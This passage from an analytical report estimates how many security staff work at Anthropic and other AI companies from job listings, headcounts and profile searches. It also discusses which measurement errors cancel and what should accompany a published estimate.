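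The security count and the total should ideally come from the same site. Combining hotfix.jobs' count of 29 security postings with Ladders' total of 186 would inflate the estimate to 755 people, because Ladders misses about half the postings on Anthropic's job board.

### Why the two estimates should stay separate

The broad listing estimate of 405 adds little support to the share estimate of 424, even though the two are close, because the calculations share inputs. Both use headcounts from the same company filing and the 8% figure from 2024, which the listing calculation needs for the team's starting size.

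The months and the hiring rate also cancel out of the listing calculation, leaving this:

security staff now = 8% × 940 + security's share of listings × 4,360

The calculation applies the old 8% to the 18% of the workforce that existed at the end of 2024, and the 7.6% share of listings to the other 82%. It gives nearly the same answer as the share calculation because 7.6% is close to 8%. That match could be a coincidence, since the 7.6% comes from a job site's category and it is unclear how broad that category is.

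With the narrow count, the listing estimate is 205, less than half of 424. "Security-adjacent" may cover a much wider group than the security team, in which case 205 could be about right for the team and 424 for the wider group. Anthropic may have found many of its security staff through transfers and personal contacts, which would make 205 too low. Or other departments may have grown faster than security since 2024, which would make 424 too high. Someone comparing Anthropic with another company would need to know which of these is true, and averaging the two estimates to get about 315 would hide the reason for the gap.

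The evidence supports a range of about 200 to 640 employees at the end of September 2026. The bottom of the range better fits a narrow definition of the security team, while the top requires both a broad definition and a share that has grown since 2024. The range excludes guards employed by outside firms.

A profile search could narrow this range. Suppose a researcher checks the matching profiles and finds that 85% are correct, while coverage could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. A team of 205 would then produce between 96 and 193 matching profiles, and a team of 424 would produce between 200 and 399. These ranges don't overlap, so 120 matching profiles would favour the smaller team and 300 would favour the larger. The search would be less decisive if coverage were outside those limits or the team were somewhere between the two sizes, but it would still add evidence that doesn't depend on the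 8% or the count of listings.

### What the evidence allows for the other four

The evidence on xAI supports only a very loose range. Seven of its listings in July 2026 were for people who protect the company or its platforms, and Rocketlist counted 217 xAI openings that month, so security made up about 3.2% of the total. The job site Simplify lists xAI as having 1,001 to 5,000 employees. If security's share of staff matches its share of listings, xAI has about 30 to 160 security staff.

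Security's share of xAI's job listings may not match its share of staff. Denain and Hutcheson found 27 xAI openings for human data work, which includes labelling examples for training models, and concluded that the company prefers to do this work in-house. xAI may hire dozens of people through one such listing but only one or two through a security listing, in which case security's share of staff would be well below 3.2%. The estimate could also be too low, because the seven security listings come from an engineering category that probably excludes the guards xAI employs in Memphis, and the calculation leaves out SpaceX staff who protect the AI business.

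OpenAI's listings allow a rough estimate of its security hiring but not of its team size. If each of its nine "Security Engineer" openings in May 2026 took six months to fill, OpenAI would hire one or two people a month. At Anthropic's recent pace, it would hire six or seven a month. The actual hiring rate is probably higher, because the nine openings come from a narrow category. OpenAI's total number of openings is also uncertain, since Rocketlist showed 952 in July and OpenAI's own board showed 819 in early August.

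This report has no usable count of security listings for Google DeepMind or Meta's AI groups, so a researcher could only estimate a minimum team size from profiles that name the AI group.

| Employer | Available inputs | Range for security staff | Inputs still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 7 security listings out of about 217, and 1,001 to 5,000 employees | About 30 to 160 | Exact headcount, and SpaceX staff who protect the AI business |
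| OpenAI | 9 narrowly defined security listings, and 819 listings in all | None | Dated headcount, and a broader count of security listings |
| Google DeepMind | No count of security listings | None | Security listings, DeepMind's headcount, and Google staff who protect it |
| Meta's AI groups | No count of security listings | None | Security listings, the groups' headcount, and Meta staff who protect them |

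Filling the gaps by applying Anthropic's 8% to every company would only rank the companies by total headcount and would provide no information about their security teams.

### Which errors cancel

Data too poor to estimate a team's size can still show that the team is growing. Suppose a profile search finds 60% of a team at two dates a year apart, and the number of correct profiles rises from 120 to 180. The team has grown from 200 to 300 people. The profile counts understate both totals and the number of people added, but they give the correct growth rate of 50%.

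This works only if coverage stays the same. If new employees were slow to update their profiles and coverage fell to 50%, the search would find 150 people, an apparent increase of 25%.

Some errors cancel in the difference between two counts but not in the percentage change. If a board has three evergreen listings throughout the year and its security listings rise from 12 to 18 in total, the increase of six is right. The percentage increase of 50% is too low, because without the evergreen listings the count rose from 9 to 15, or 67%. A researcher should therefore decide which errors are most likely before choosing between a percentage and a difference.

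Rankings are more reliable when the same person applies the same rule to each company on the same date. In July, hotfix.jobs had 29 security listings for Anthropic and 8 for xAI, so the site would need to have missed another 21 at xAI for the two companies to be equal. The ranking is therefore fairly reliable for openings. It is weaker evidence of which company has more security staff, because Davis and colleagues found that employers that are growing faster also tend to fill jobs faster.

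| Error | Size of one team | Growth at one employer | Ranking of employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some security staff have no profile | Remains | Cancels in a percentage if coverage is steady | Cancels if coverage is the same at each employer |
| Staff update their profiles late | Remains | Cancels in a percentage if the team grows at a steady rate | Remains if one team is growing faster |
| Evergreen listings stay on the board | Remains | Cancels in a difference | Remains unless each board has the same number |
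| A job site uses a broad category | Remains | Mostly cancels if the site keeps the same rule | Partly cancels if one site covers each employer |
| Parent-company staff do some of the work | Remains | Cancels in a difference if their number stays the same | Remains |

Outsourced guards mainly distort rankings, and transfers mainly distort measures of growth. None of the errors in the table reliably cancels out in an estimate of one team's absolute size.

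### What to publish with an estimate

A published estimate is useful to other people only if they can see how the researcher reached it. It should state:

- **Date:** the date of every input, including any old percentage.
- **Definition:** who counts as security staff, and whether the total includes guards, abuse investigators or safety researchers.
- **Source:** the job board, job site, profile search or company statement behind each number.
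- **Cleaning rule:** how the researcher handled duplicates, evergreen listings and doubtful profiles.
- **Correction:** the precision and coverage, or the number of hires per listing, and which of these are assumptions.
- **Range:** the lowest and highest plausible results, and the input that accounts for most of the difference.

For Anthropic, a short version might read: "About 200 to 640 employees worked in or near security on 30 September 2026, excluding contractors. The low figure uses 12 security listings from May 2026, counting one job twice because it was advertised in two cities, and assumes these listings led to hires at the company's average rate. The high figure assumes 12% of staff work in security, compared with the 8% Anthropic reported in 2024. Most of the gap comes from uncertainty about the share of staff in security and the lack of a clear definition of who counts."
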